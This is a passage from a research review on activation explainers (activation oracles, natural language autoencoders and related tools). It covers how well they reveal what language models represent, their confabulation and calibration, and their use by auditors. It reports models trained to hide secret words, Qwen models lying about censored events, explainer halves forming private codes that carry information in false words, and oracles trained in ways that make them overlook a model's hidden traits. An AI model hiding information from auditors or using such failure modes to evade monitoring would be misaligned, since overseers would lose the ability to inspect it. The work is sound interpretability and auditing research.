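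A shared explainer therefore probably loses little on questions like those it trained on, but much more on unfamiliar ones. The loss on unfamiliar questions is serious for auditors, who are usually looking for something nobody included in the training data. A shared explainer also seems to lose specific facts first, since self-explanation had its most consistent advantage across UAV's targets on factual questions. Results for classification and summaries were mixed.

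#### Borrowing a stronger explainer

A shared explainer can still be the better choice if the target is too weak to explain itself well. Meng and colleagues used their 27-billion-parameter Gemma explainer to label features of two smaller Gemma models. They ran both models on the same text and learned a matrix W and a vector b that convert an activation x from the small model into one the explainer can use:

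A(x) = Wx + b.

A feature is a direction v that the model adds to an activation, so its translation is the change it causes in the output of A, which is A(x + v) − A(x) = Wv because b cancels out. Learning W and b requires only ordinary text and no labelled features from the small model.

On features with especially reliable labels, the borrowed explainer agreed with the existing labels 17.4% of the time for the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.7% for an explainer trained from that model itself. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the borrowed explainer did worse, at 32.1% compared with 39.4%. So a larger explainer can make up for imperfect translation, but only when the model's own explainer is poor. Each figure comes from a single training run. All three models also belong to one family and split text into the same tokens, which makes translation easier than it would be between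 unrelated models.

### Images, tables and other data

Even the more general explainers mostly handle one kind of data each. Activation oracles, NLAs and UAV handle text, the Transferable Vision Explainer handles images, and ExplainerPFN handles tables. Uni-NLX combines text and images, but its inputs always include an image.

UAV's adapter could in principle accept activations from other kinds of network. Its design comes from systems that connect an image encoder to a language model so the language model can describe pictures. An adapter of the same type might connect an X-ray classifier to UAV's decoder.

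The training data are harder to replace. In UAV's first stage, the decoder learns to reproduce the text that led to an activation, but an activation produced by an X-ray has no such text. Researchers could use the radiologist's report, but then the explainer would learn what a radiologist would write about the image, which might differ from what the classifier represents. Meng and colleagues' translation method has a similar limit, because both models must process the same tokens.

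The NLA objective looks easier to extend because it only compares an activation with its reconstruction, and the activation could come from any network. But both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model, and an image classifier can't write or read explanations. An NLA for a classifier would need both halves built from a separate language model, which would bring back the problem of translating between different internal formats. A model like MAIRA-2, which takes images and writes reports, would probably be a better place to start. Audio and protein models would raise the same difficulties, and people may lack ordinary words for much of what a protein model represents.

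### Choosing a method automatically

Software can save work without a general explainer. PnPXAI, a 2025 framework, detects a model's architecture, recommends existing explanation methods that suit it and tunes their settings. It can cover several kinds of data because it includes methods for each.

In the break-even calculation, a user of such software has no explainer to train but still spends b on every explanation. Automatic tuning also needs a score to optimise, and that score may be misleading. For example, some settings may score best on a deletion test because the target responds oddly to blank patches. PnPXAI would save the most time for someone who needs a few explanations for each of many models, the case in which a trained explainer is hardest to justify.

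### Building the explanation into the model

A developer can also design a model so that it needs no separate explainer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. It links each output to the input tokens that affected it, to concepts people can recognise, and to similar training data.

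The concepts sit between the main network and the layer that chooses words. For each possible word y, the model's score is

ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, the sum runs over all the concepts, and ρ(y) is a remainder that no concept accounts for. Suppose the word "olive" has a score of 5, with 3 from "Mediterranean cuisine", 1 from "recipes" and 1 from the remainder. Removing the first concept would reduce the score to exactly 2, because the model really does compute the score by adding these parts.

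Steerling-8B also avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs in deletion tests. It was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so an input with a token missing is similar to its training inputs.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge three limits. The sum is exact for the last step, but it doesn't show how the main network identified a text as being about Mediterranean cuisine. A concept's label can also be incomplete. One labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, even though its numerical contribution would still be correct. The link to training data identifies texts that the model represents similarly, but it doesn't establish that those texts caused the output.

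Most of the work comes before anyone asks for an explanation. No suitable list of concepts existed for Steerling-8B, so the researchers built a system to extract more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and label over a trillion tokens of training text. The concept module makes up 4% of the model's parameters. Its effect on performance was small and did not grow with model size. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

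This approach saves the most work for the developer of a new model, since nobody has to build an explainer and each explanation after training takes almost no extra work. It doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model that someone else has already trained in the ordinary way. Activation oracles and NLAs are meant for that case.

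## Does an activation explanation draw on the activation or on a guess?

An explanation can draw on the activation or on a guess, and a correct explanation does not by itself show which. On an early benchmark, explainers did no better on average than an ordinary model given only the text. More careful tests show that some explainers pick up information from the activation that isn't in the text, though it may only be a crude trace of fine-tuning.

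### Two ways to be right by accident

In text inversion, an explainer recovers the input text from an activation and answers from that text. Suppose the target model reads "Tom ate the prawns and came out in a rash", and an auditor asks the explainer what cause the target inferred for the rash. The explainer can recover the mentions of prawns and a rash from the activation and answer "a prawn allergy", even if the target never connected the two. An auditor who has the text could get the same answer by reading it.

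An explainer can also answer from its own knowledge. If the text is only "Marie Curie" and the question is where the target thinks Curie was born, most language models will say Poland. They would say the same about a target trained to believe she was born in Brazil. The explainer is usually a copy of the target, so the two mostly know the same things, and the answer is right often enough that the problem is easy to miss.

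The two can also combine, when an explainer recovers a name from the activation and supplies the fact itself.

### What an early benchmark measured

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested LatentQA and Patchscopes on an existing benchmark. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who tested whether models explain themselves better.) The target model processes text about a subject, such as the United States, and the explainer must name a related fact, such as the currency. For comparison, they gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model, without any activations.

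With Llama-3.1-8B, LatentQA and the text-only model both averaged 64% over six kinds of fact, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model averaged 68%, LatentQA 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A high score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that an explainer has any information about the target beyond what was in the text it was given.

The researchers also checked whether text inversion was possible. They trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer 15 activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the benchmark questions from the reconstructions, and it also averaged about 64%. This shows that the activations contain enough of the text for inversion to work, but it doesn't show that LatentQA uses inversion.

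### Facts that exist only in the weights

To rule out text inversion, Li and colleagues needed facts that the target had learned but that were not in the text. Their test, PersonaQA, uses invented people. They fine-tuned a target on biographies and interviews that gave each person a country, a favourite food, a favourite drink, a kind of music, a sport and a board game. The questions then mentioned the person but not these facts, so an explainer could find them only in what the target had added to the activation.

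There are three versions. In the original, the facts fit the stereotypes that go with each name. The shuffled version reassigns those facts at random, and the fantasy version uses invented people and facts. The table gives Llama's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six kinds of fact.

| Method | Original | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Patchscopes | 23 | 12 | 0 |
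| LatentQA | 33 | 4 | 0 |

LatentQA's 33% is less impressive given its shuffled results, none of which differed significantly from the text-only model's. Patchscopes did better mainly on sports and board games, but it gives one answer per layer, and the researchers counted it as correct if any of those answers was right. Because there are so few common sports, some answers would be right by luck.

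When the explainers received activations from the target with shuffled facts, their answers matched the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled ones, so they were apparently guessing from the names. The zeros in the fantasy column are harder to interpret, because an explainer would have had to produce invented words it had never seen.

The researchers then trained the explainer on the fantasy facts. LatentQA averaged 24% when the target had also been trained on them and 27% when it had not. These scores are not far above guessing, since each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers. Still, training the target on the facts made no visible difference to the explainer's answers about it.

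### The reply from activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their oracles, which were trained on more varied tasks than LatentQA. The original dataset was not public, so they built their own shuffled version with 100 people and 500 texts about each. For example, the target read only "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to answer "What is this person's favorite food?"

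On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained explainer to about 14% for a fully trained oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. That is better than LatentQA did, but the figures are hard to interpret.

Nobody knows the highest score the activations would allow, because many of the facts applied to only three to five people, too few to train a linear probe to check what the activations contained. On a related dataset where Li and colleagues could train probes, the probes averaged only 25%, so 14% may be closer to the maximum than it looks.

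The targets' recall of the facts also depended on the type of question. They answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, where random guessing would score 50%. Perhaps the activations for the name barely contain the facts, which emerge only when the model starts writing a familiar kind of sentence.

Haiku's 35% isn't directly comparable with the other scores because its oracle was trained differently. For example, the training changed all of the oracle's weights instead of adding an adapter, and it used activations from a single layer. Adding more training tasks made no clear difference to Haiku's score, so the score isn't evidence that varied training helps.

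Training may also make the oracle better at guessing. It learns to give short, plausible answers, and that alone could raise its score above 5%. Giving it the activations for a different person would show how much of the 14% comes from guessing.

The yes/no questions are better evidence that the oracles drew on the activations. Half of the correct answers were "no", and because the facts were shuffled, stereotypes did not help in guessing them. The oracles for Llama and Qwen still did better on these questions than the fine-tuned targets themselves.

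### Keeping the words and changing the situation

More than half of an oracle's training examples involve predicting nearby tokens, so it is trained to recover nearby text (text inversion). In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues designed tasks where this would not help.

One experiment used pairs of problems for Qwen3-32B. The complete version might give a swimming pool's length and width (25 metres by 10 metres), while the incomplete version gives only its floor area. Partway through the incomplete problem, the researchers inserted a neutral phrase from Qwen's work on the complete one, such as "That means we only need to". They then gave the oracle the activations for this phrase and asked whether Qwen was missing any information.

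The oracle answered yes for 59% of the complete problems and 57% of the incomplete ones. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it named the missing fact at most once. This suggests that the oracle responded to the phrase and not to Qwen's situation. The evidence would be stronger if a linear probe had shown that the activations for such a bland phrase differed in a relevant way between complete and incomplete problems.

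Another test started with cases where the oracle had correctly explained why Qwen stopped to reconsider. The researchers changed Qwen's earlier reasoning but kept the tokens that supplied the activations the same. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but all eight explanations repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. For example, when the researchers changed Qwen's check of 17 × 23 from algebra to the last digit, the oracle mentioned the last digit, but the sentence before the tokens had mentioned the units digit.

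Text inversion does not explain everything the oracle got right. Across 2,300 places where Qwen reconsidered, the oracle gave a specific and correct reason about 10% of the time. The figure fell to about 5% after the researchers removed the cases that an ordinary model could answer from the preceding text.

The same study found a clear case of an oracle using its own knowledge. Qwen models know about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings but lie about them or refuse to discuss them. The oracle correctly reported that Qwen was hiding information. However, an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript did about as well, and the oracle revealed the censored facts more readily without activations than with them. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it already knew the facts, and the fine-tuning had apparently weakened its restrictions on discussing them.

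Oracles did well at detecting vectors that the researchers had added to Qwen's activations. At a low strength, a "pirate" vector left Qwen's reply almost unchanged. A language model reading the reply did not detect the vector but the oracle did, so the oracle's information could not have come from the text.

### The same text from models with different secrets

In September 2026, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues applied the same principle to fine-tuned models in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained three copies of each of four open models to play Taboo, the secret-word game, using "moon", "ship" and "snow" as the three copies' secret words. They then ran the same prompts through all three copies and explained the activations with the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained on the original models.

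None of the prompts contained the three secret words. One prompt was "Answer with a single word only. What is the secret word in this text?" At the same token of this prompt, the explanation for one copy of Gemma-3-12B mentioned trivia about the moon, the explanation for another mentioned word associations for "ship", and the explanation for the third mentioned vocabulary related to snow and ice. Across the token positions where the text was identical, explanations named the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time.

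The difference in answers must come from the activations. Text inversion would recover the same text three times, which would lead to the same answer each time. A lucky guess can't explain the difference either, because an explainer that tends to guess "moon" when someone mentions a secret word would do so for all three copies.

The control does not show which feature of the activations the explainer responded to. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves strong biases in a model's activations, which simple tools can find even in the first few tokens of random text. Training a model to talk around the word "moon" might therefore add a faint moon signal to everything it processes, like the pirate vector. An explainer that reports this signal is using the activation, but it might not find a secret that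 a model picked up during ordinary training. The signal is also weak evidence that the model was "thinking" about the moon at that point.

Researchers can dilute such traces by mixing in other data. In two of their secret-keeping games, Karvonen and colleagues used ordinary chat for 90% of the fine-tuning data. Their oracle still found some of the secrets, so a strong trace probably doesn't fully explain its success.

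The control also does not test the rest of an explanation. The explanation that mentioned the moon described a trivia quiz that was not in the prompt.

### When the activation contains the answer and the oracle misses it

An oracle can also fail to report something the activation contains. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, published in July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They compared three kinds of oracle, trained on activations from the original Qwen, from a copy hiding a different word than the target, or from a copy hiding the same word.

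Surprisingly, the oracle that had trained on the "leaf" model was the worst at finding "leaf". The table shows how often each kind of oracle found the secret word in models trained only on the word game to give helpful clues. Another language model judged whether an answer came close to the word.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
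|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The other oracles could find the word in the same activations, and the failure was specific to that word. When a target hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

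The likely cause is the oracles' training. The word left a trace in every activation the "leaf" oracle trained on, but the correct answers were about other things, so the oracle could improve its score by learning to ignore the trace.

Training a new oracle on the suspect model, an obvious way for auditors to adapt the tool, could teach the oracle to overlook any persistent hidden trait the model has.

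The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and five words. For targets trained to refuse all attempts to extract the word, every kind of oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

### How much does the original activation add?

Even when an explainer needs activations, it may not need the ones from the run in question. In October 2026, Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, using monitors that give only yes/no answers.

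A target model had to answer whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong. The user added a hint in favour of one answer. When the target gave that answer, a monitor had to predict whether the target would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor was a low-rank adapter that switched on only after the target had answered, so it could use everything the target had computed but could not change the answer.

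The researchers trained some monitors on the original run and others on reruns of the same target that changed its computations while keeping much of the content:

- In the paraphrased rerun, the post had slightly different wording.
- The repackaged rerun put the whole conversation, word for word, into a single user message.
- Another rerun kept the conversation intact but added a system prompt saying that it was a replay.

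Every monitor had to predict what the target had done in the original run. The table shows each monitor's AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random case where the hint changed the answer than to a random case where it didn't. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

| Monitor's source | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
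| Repackaged | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Lead of one answer over the other | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original run was best for every target, but it beat the best rerun by at most 0.014. If the monitors compared 1,000 pairs of cases, access to the original run would correct at most about 14 of them. The last row measures only how much more probable the hinted answer was than the alternative in the original run. It came close even though it is not a trained monitor.

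The original activations often helped more when rewording the post changed the answer the target gave without the hint. The simple lead measure did much worse on these cases, and its AUROC fell by as much as 0.275. So the original activations seem to be most useful when the target's behaviour depends on details that a summary of the conversation would miss.

These results show that the target can recreate most of the useful information by processing the same text again. Every rerun still used the target's own activations, so the results do not mean that activations are useless. The monitors were also trained for a single yes/no question, and an explainer that writes free text might benefit either more or less from the original run than they did.

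### What a sound study needs

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of work by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends two standard checks for future oracles: testing them on tasks that text inversion cannot solve, and running them without activations. The PersonaQA and secret-word experiments suggest how to build these checks into a stronger test.

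A study should include an input-only baseline, which is a model that receives the question and all the text the target model processed, but no activations. The baseline should be as capable as the explainer and have similar training in answering questions. Otherwise the explainer may score higher only because it gives shorter answers. If the explainer does no better than this baseline, there is little reason to use activations for the task.

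The researchers should also swap the activations while keeping the text and the question the same. For example, they could teach one copy of a model that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza and another that it is sushi, then give both the text "My name is Maria Silva". If the explainer outputs "pizza" for 30% of prompts with the first copy and 29% with the second, it is probably guessing a popular food. If the second figure is 3%, most of its "pizza" answers with the first copy depend on the activation.

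The swap works only if the facts are absent from the text. If one prompt mentioned pizza and the other sushi, an explainer could pass by text inversion. Mixing the facts into a large amount of ordinary training data would make it harder for the explainer to pass by detecting a crude trace of fine-tuning. Each fact should also have enough examples to train a linear probe. If the probe can find the fact and the explainer can't, the explainer is missing information that the activation contains. If neither can find it, the activation may not contain it.

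## How often are activation explanations false, and can the errors be caught?

Most claims in explanations from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are false or unsupported by the text the target model was processing. Auditors can catch some of these errors, known as confabulations, mainly when they have the original text or a short list of possible answers.

### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

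Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check each claim in the explanations. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, 64% of the NLA's claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about a particular person or thing and 24% of claims about finer details. The false claims were usually still related to the text. For example, when the passage was about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

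The researchers also explained the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim in the final token's explanation was more often true if it also appeared in the explanations of earlier tokens. They therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to details that recur. They could test this approach only on claims about the text. It may work less well on claims about the model's reasoning, which matter more to auditors.

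The reconstructor, the half of the NLA that turns text back into an activation, is a poor tool for detecting false claims. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual explanations were noisy.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training for the Claude models, even though true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do. In Zhang and Turner's normally trained NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning reduced the share of accurate claims from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end.

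### Useful explanations full of unsupported claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and accuracy separately. They tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and trained three more with the same recipe. One language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did three jobs:

- As a reader, it saw only the explanation and answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense.
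- As a fact-checker, it compared each claim with the original text and marked it as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- As an editor, it saw only the explanation and counted faults such as repetition and self-contradiction.

With the released NLAs, the reader answered 79% to 86% of the classification questions correctly and picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Yet 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, and these claims made up more than half of the wording.

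An inaccurate explanation can still be useful because many questions need only the general idea. In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. A reader could still tell that the text was about somebody's real name.

The explanations also contained some finer information. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give different answers to the same question, as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" do when the question is who lent the book. They measured the probability the reader gave to the right answer with the matching explanation, and again with the other text's explanation. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second rose from 0.6–1.1 at the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred training steps.

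Confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. The researchers combined the rate of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults into an index, which correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, an open Swiss model. These correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. Most claims were already unsupported when reinforcement learning began, and their share then rose by no more than about 11 percentage points.

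#### Support in the text is not truth about the activation

The fact-checker compared explanations with the text, not with the activation. It skipped predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation, because these couldn't be checked against the text. A claim with no support in the text could still be true of the activation. For example, the explanations that led researchers to Claude Opus 4.6's faulty training data mentioned Russian before the user's message contained any obvious clue, so a fact-checker might have marked those mentions as unsupported.

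A supported claim could also be false of the activation, if the verbalizer guessed something about the text that the target did not represent at that point. Nobody therefore knows what share of claims misdescribe the activation, and the figure of 76% to 93% does not measure it. But three different wrong names are unlikely to all be good descriptions of what the model represented.

### What ordinary reconstruction can't reward

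Lek and colleagues argue that the usual reward ignores some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). An explanation that correctly describes it as horizontal rules out half the possibilities.

The reconstructor must now output one vector of length 1. If it outputs "right", the squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, an average of 2. If it outputs "up", the error is 2 in both cases. Without the explanation, outputting "right" gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 for the four possibilities, which also average 2. The explanation therefore earns no extra reward, although it is true and informative.

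In general, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the mean of all the activations that fit the explanation. In the example, the mean is zero with or without the explanation.

Flow-NLA, the researchers' alternative, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise. The noisy copy is

x = ah + bε,

where h is the activation, ε is random noise, and a² + b² = 1. Suppose the activation points right, b is 0.6 times a, and the noisy copy is a × (0.55, 0.5). This is almost as close to "up" as to "right". Without the explanation, the best estimate of the activation is about (0.48, 0.41), and its squared error is 0.44. With the explanation, "up" is impossible, so the best estimate moves to about (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.01.

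The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ.

Here z is the explanation, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and E is the average over random noise. The noise level λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8 (nearly all noise) to 8 (nearly all signal). In the four-direction example, the word "horizontal" raises the average reward by about log 2, the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

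The table compares the two kinds of training. "Behaviour" measures how well the explanation predicts whether the target answers, refuses or asks for clarification. All figures are out of 100.

| Target and NLA | Classification | Behaviour | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Share of wording in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | 79.4 | 82.7 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 79.7 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 68.3 |
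| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 54.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, released | 84.7 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B, retrained | 84.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 44.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 33.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, retrained | 77.5 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 41.5 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 | 38.9 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims for every target and was about as useful overall, although its behaviour score was a little lower for Qwen and Apertus. It also had fewer writing faults. But at least 60% of its claims still lacked support, so it mostly prevents training from making the problem worse.

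It is not clear why the new reward helps. The four-direction argument is about information, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it does not favor a true claim over an equally informative false one. Flow-NLA also departed from the ordinary recipe by scoring explanations with a running average of the reconstructor instead of its latest version, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement.

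### Testing one claim at a time

A good reconstruction score applies to a whole explanation. To find out which claims matter to it, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and measured

Δr = r(original explanation) − r(explanation with one claim changed),

where r is the reconstruction score, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. If Δr is above a threshold such as 0.05, the reconstruction depends on that claim.

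The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had a score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of its 1,517 specific claims passed this test. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the figure to 4.2%. These are minimum estimates because the method is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

The score seems to come from the general meaning of the explanation. Paraphrasing the explanation kept 89% of the score, while hiding its content words left only 4%. Many of the details may not be in the activation, since linear probes did about three times worse at recovering specific facts than the gist. If the details are missing, a verbalizer that has learned to write detailed paragraphs has to get them from somewhere else, and better training would not supply them. When Dingeto sampled five explanations and had a judge choose the most truthful, the share of false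 claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

#### False words that help reconstruction

Dingeto also trained small language models on stories generated from a template, so the facts in each story were known exactly. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's explanation placed her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Replacing "market" lowered the score by 0.10, so the reconstructor was relying on a false word. The two halves of the NLA had apparently learned to use "market" to encode something about the activation other than the word's ordinary meaning.

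Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, but a separately trained reconstructor did not share them. With the original reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the claims in the affected categories passed the test, compared with 8% to 23% with the separate one. True claims still passed.

Zhang and Turner's deliberately false NLA may have reconstructed activations so well partly because it used a private code, in which false claims vary with the text in a pattern the reconstructor can learn. The few accurate words in its explanations may also have helped.

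The paraphrasing test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to look for hidden codes might miss this kind, because a paraphrase would keep the claim that Mia is at a market. Swapping in an independent reconstructor is a better check. There is no direct evidence yet that the released NLAs use such codes, and the Qwen NLA depended on few of its specific claims.

### Making the target model easier to check

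Dingeto's solution is to change the target model. During the target's training, small linear classifiers try to predict chosen facts from its activations, and the training reduces

L = L_language + w × L_facts.

L_language is the usual error in predicting text, L_facts is the classifiers' error, and w sets how much L_facts counts. Training on this combined loss encourages the target to store the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read.

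In the story experiments, new NLAs trained on these models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on real text. Dingeto chose 64 common words and tested whether an NLA could report which had appeared recently. The NLA's claims were right 44% of the time for the target model with the extra training, compared with 6% for an otherwise similar target without it.

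A fresh probe was more reliable than the NLA's prose. Given one true and one false claim from the NLA, the probe ranked the true one higher 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a probe on the ordinary target. It also withstood an attack that defeated the reconstruction score. The attacker replaced a true word in the explanation with the false word that harmed the score least, which removed about 87% of the penalty for a random false word. The probe still ranked true words above these replacements 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary target did no better than chance.

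The method protects only words chosen in advance, and the retrained model had no advantage on words outside the chosen 64. An auditor looking for an unknown motive would not know which words to choose, and applying the method to a finished model requires further training. The benefit also fades, mostly within 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, unless developers keep the classifiers running. With 64 words, the harm to the model's text prediction was too small to measure reliably, but with 512 it was substantial.

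### Rewarding accurate explanations

A simpler remedy is to reward the verbalizer for making true claims. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 steps to the end of training. In these steps, a language model rewarded claims that the text showed to be true and penalised those it showed to be false. Accuracy improved substantially. The NLA got worse at naming concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations, but its other scores did not clearly fall.

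They kept this phase short because a longer one made the explanations vague and full of hedges. A verbalizer can avoid false claims by claiming very little. Bauer and colleagues saw the opposite effect in activation oracles: when new training data made the answers more specific, the score for invented details at first got worse. Their benchmark measures vagueness and invention separately, which is sensible because it is easy to improve one at the expense of the other.

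#### Rebuilding the text before answering

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, split the explainer's work between two models. In their method, AVPO, the first model reconstructs the original text from a single activation, without access to the user's question. The second answers the question using only that reconstruction. If an answer is wrong, an auditor can check whether the error was already in the reconstructed text.

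The first model starts by learning to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens. It then writes eight reconstructions of each one, and a program scores them with

R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A.

G measures whether the reconstruction supports a correct answer about the general meaning, D does the same for a detail, and A measures the overlap in names and numbers. Further training makes the model more likely to write the better reconstructions and less likely to write the worse ones. Training on only the better ones barely helped.

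On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AVPO's score for answering questions rose from 0.389 before this stage to 0.624 after four rounds. The best earlier explainer scored 0.492. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the model that supplied the training rewards also judged the test.

One test used 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, which were unlike anything in the training data, and another model helped judge the results. The table shows how often each explainer was right about a patient and how often it made up a name.

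| Explainer | Correct name | Invented name | Correct sex | Key finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 100% | 2% |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 8% | 87% | 100% | 4% |
| AVPO before the reward stage | 0% | 6% | 96% | 11% |
| AVPO after four rounds | 3% | 10% | 70% | 12% |

AVPO invented far fewer names, but it rarely found the right one. Its rate of invention was already low before the reward stage, which raised it slightly. The rate is probably low because of the two-part design, since a model that reads a text with no name in it can decline to answer, while an oracle asked for a name nearly always supplies one. The reward stage also reduced accuracy on the patient's sex to 70%, the same as a model with no information about the patient, and made the reconstructions more repetitive.

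Zhao and colleagues deliberately train for text inversion, so AVPO is suited to recovering a text's content. It can't separately show what the target model inferred from that text, such as that it might be in a test.

### Can an oracle tell when it is wrong?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an activation oracle. When asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently made up a story about how memorable a brand name was. They found such errors harder to spot than those of NLAs, because the oracle can use the question to build a plausible answer.

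Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a confidence score that would warn an auditor. They used the Taboo game with 20 secret words and tested four oracles from the Qwen and Gemma families on 6,000 samples each. They compared five scores:

- Candidate scoring calculates how probable the oracle finds each of the 20 words as an answer, and divides by the total.
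- Agreement asks the same question 20 times with some randomness and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer.
- Answer probability is the probability of the word the oracle wrote.
- Label scoring asks how confident the oracle is and uses the probability it gives to the label "very high".
- Stated confidence asks the oracle to write a number from 0 to 100.

A score is calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The researchers sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

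ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|,

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle stated a confidence of 100 almost every time but was right only 21.7% of the time, so its calibration error was 0.783.

The table shows the range across the four oracles. AUROC here measures how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

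| Confidence score | Answers correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate scoring | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Label scoring | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Stated confidence | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

Candidate scoring separated right answers from wrong ones best, and it also found more of the secret words. When oracles answer freely, they often give generic answers like "secret" or "password", which takes probability away from the real word. Even when none of the 20 free answers was correct, candidate scoring found the word about a quarter of the time.

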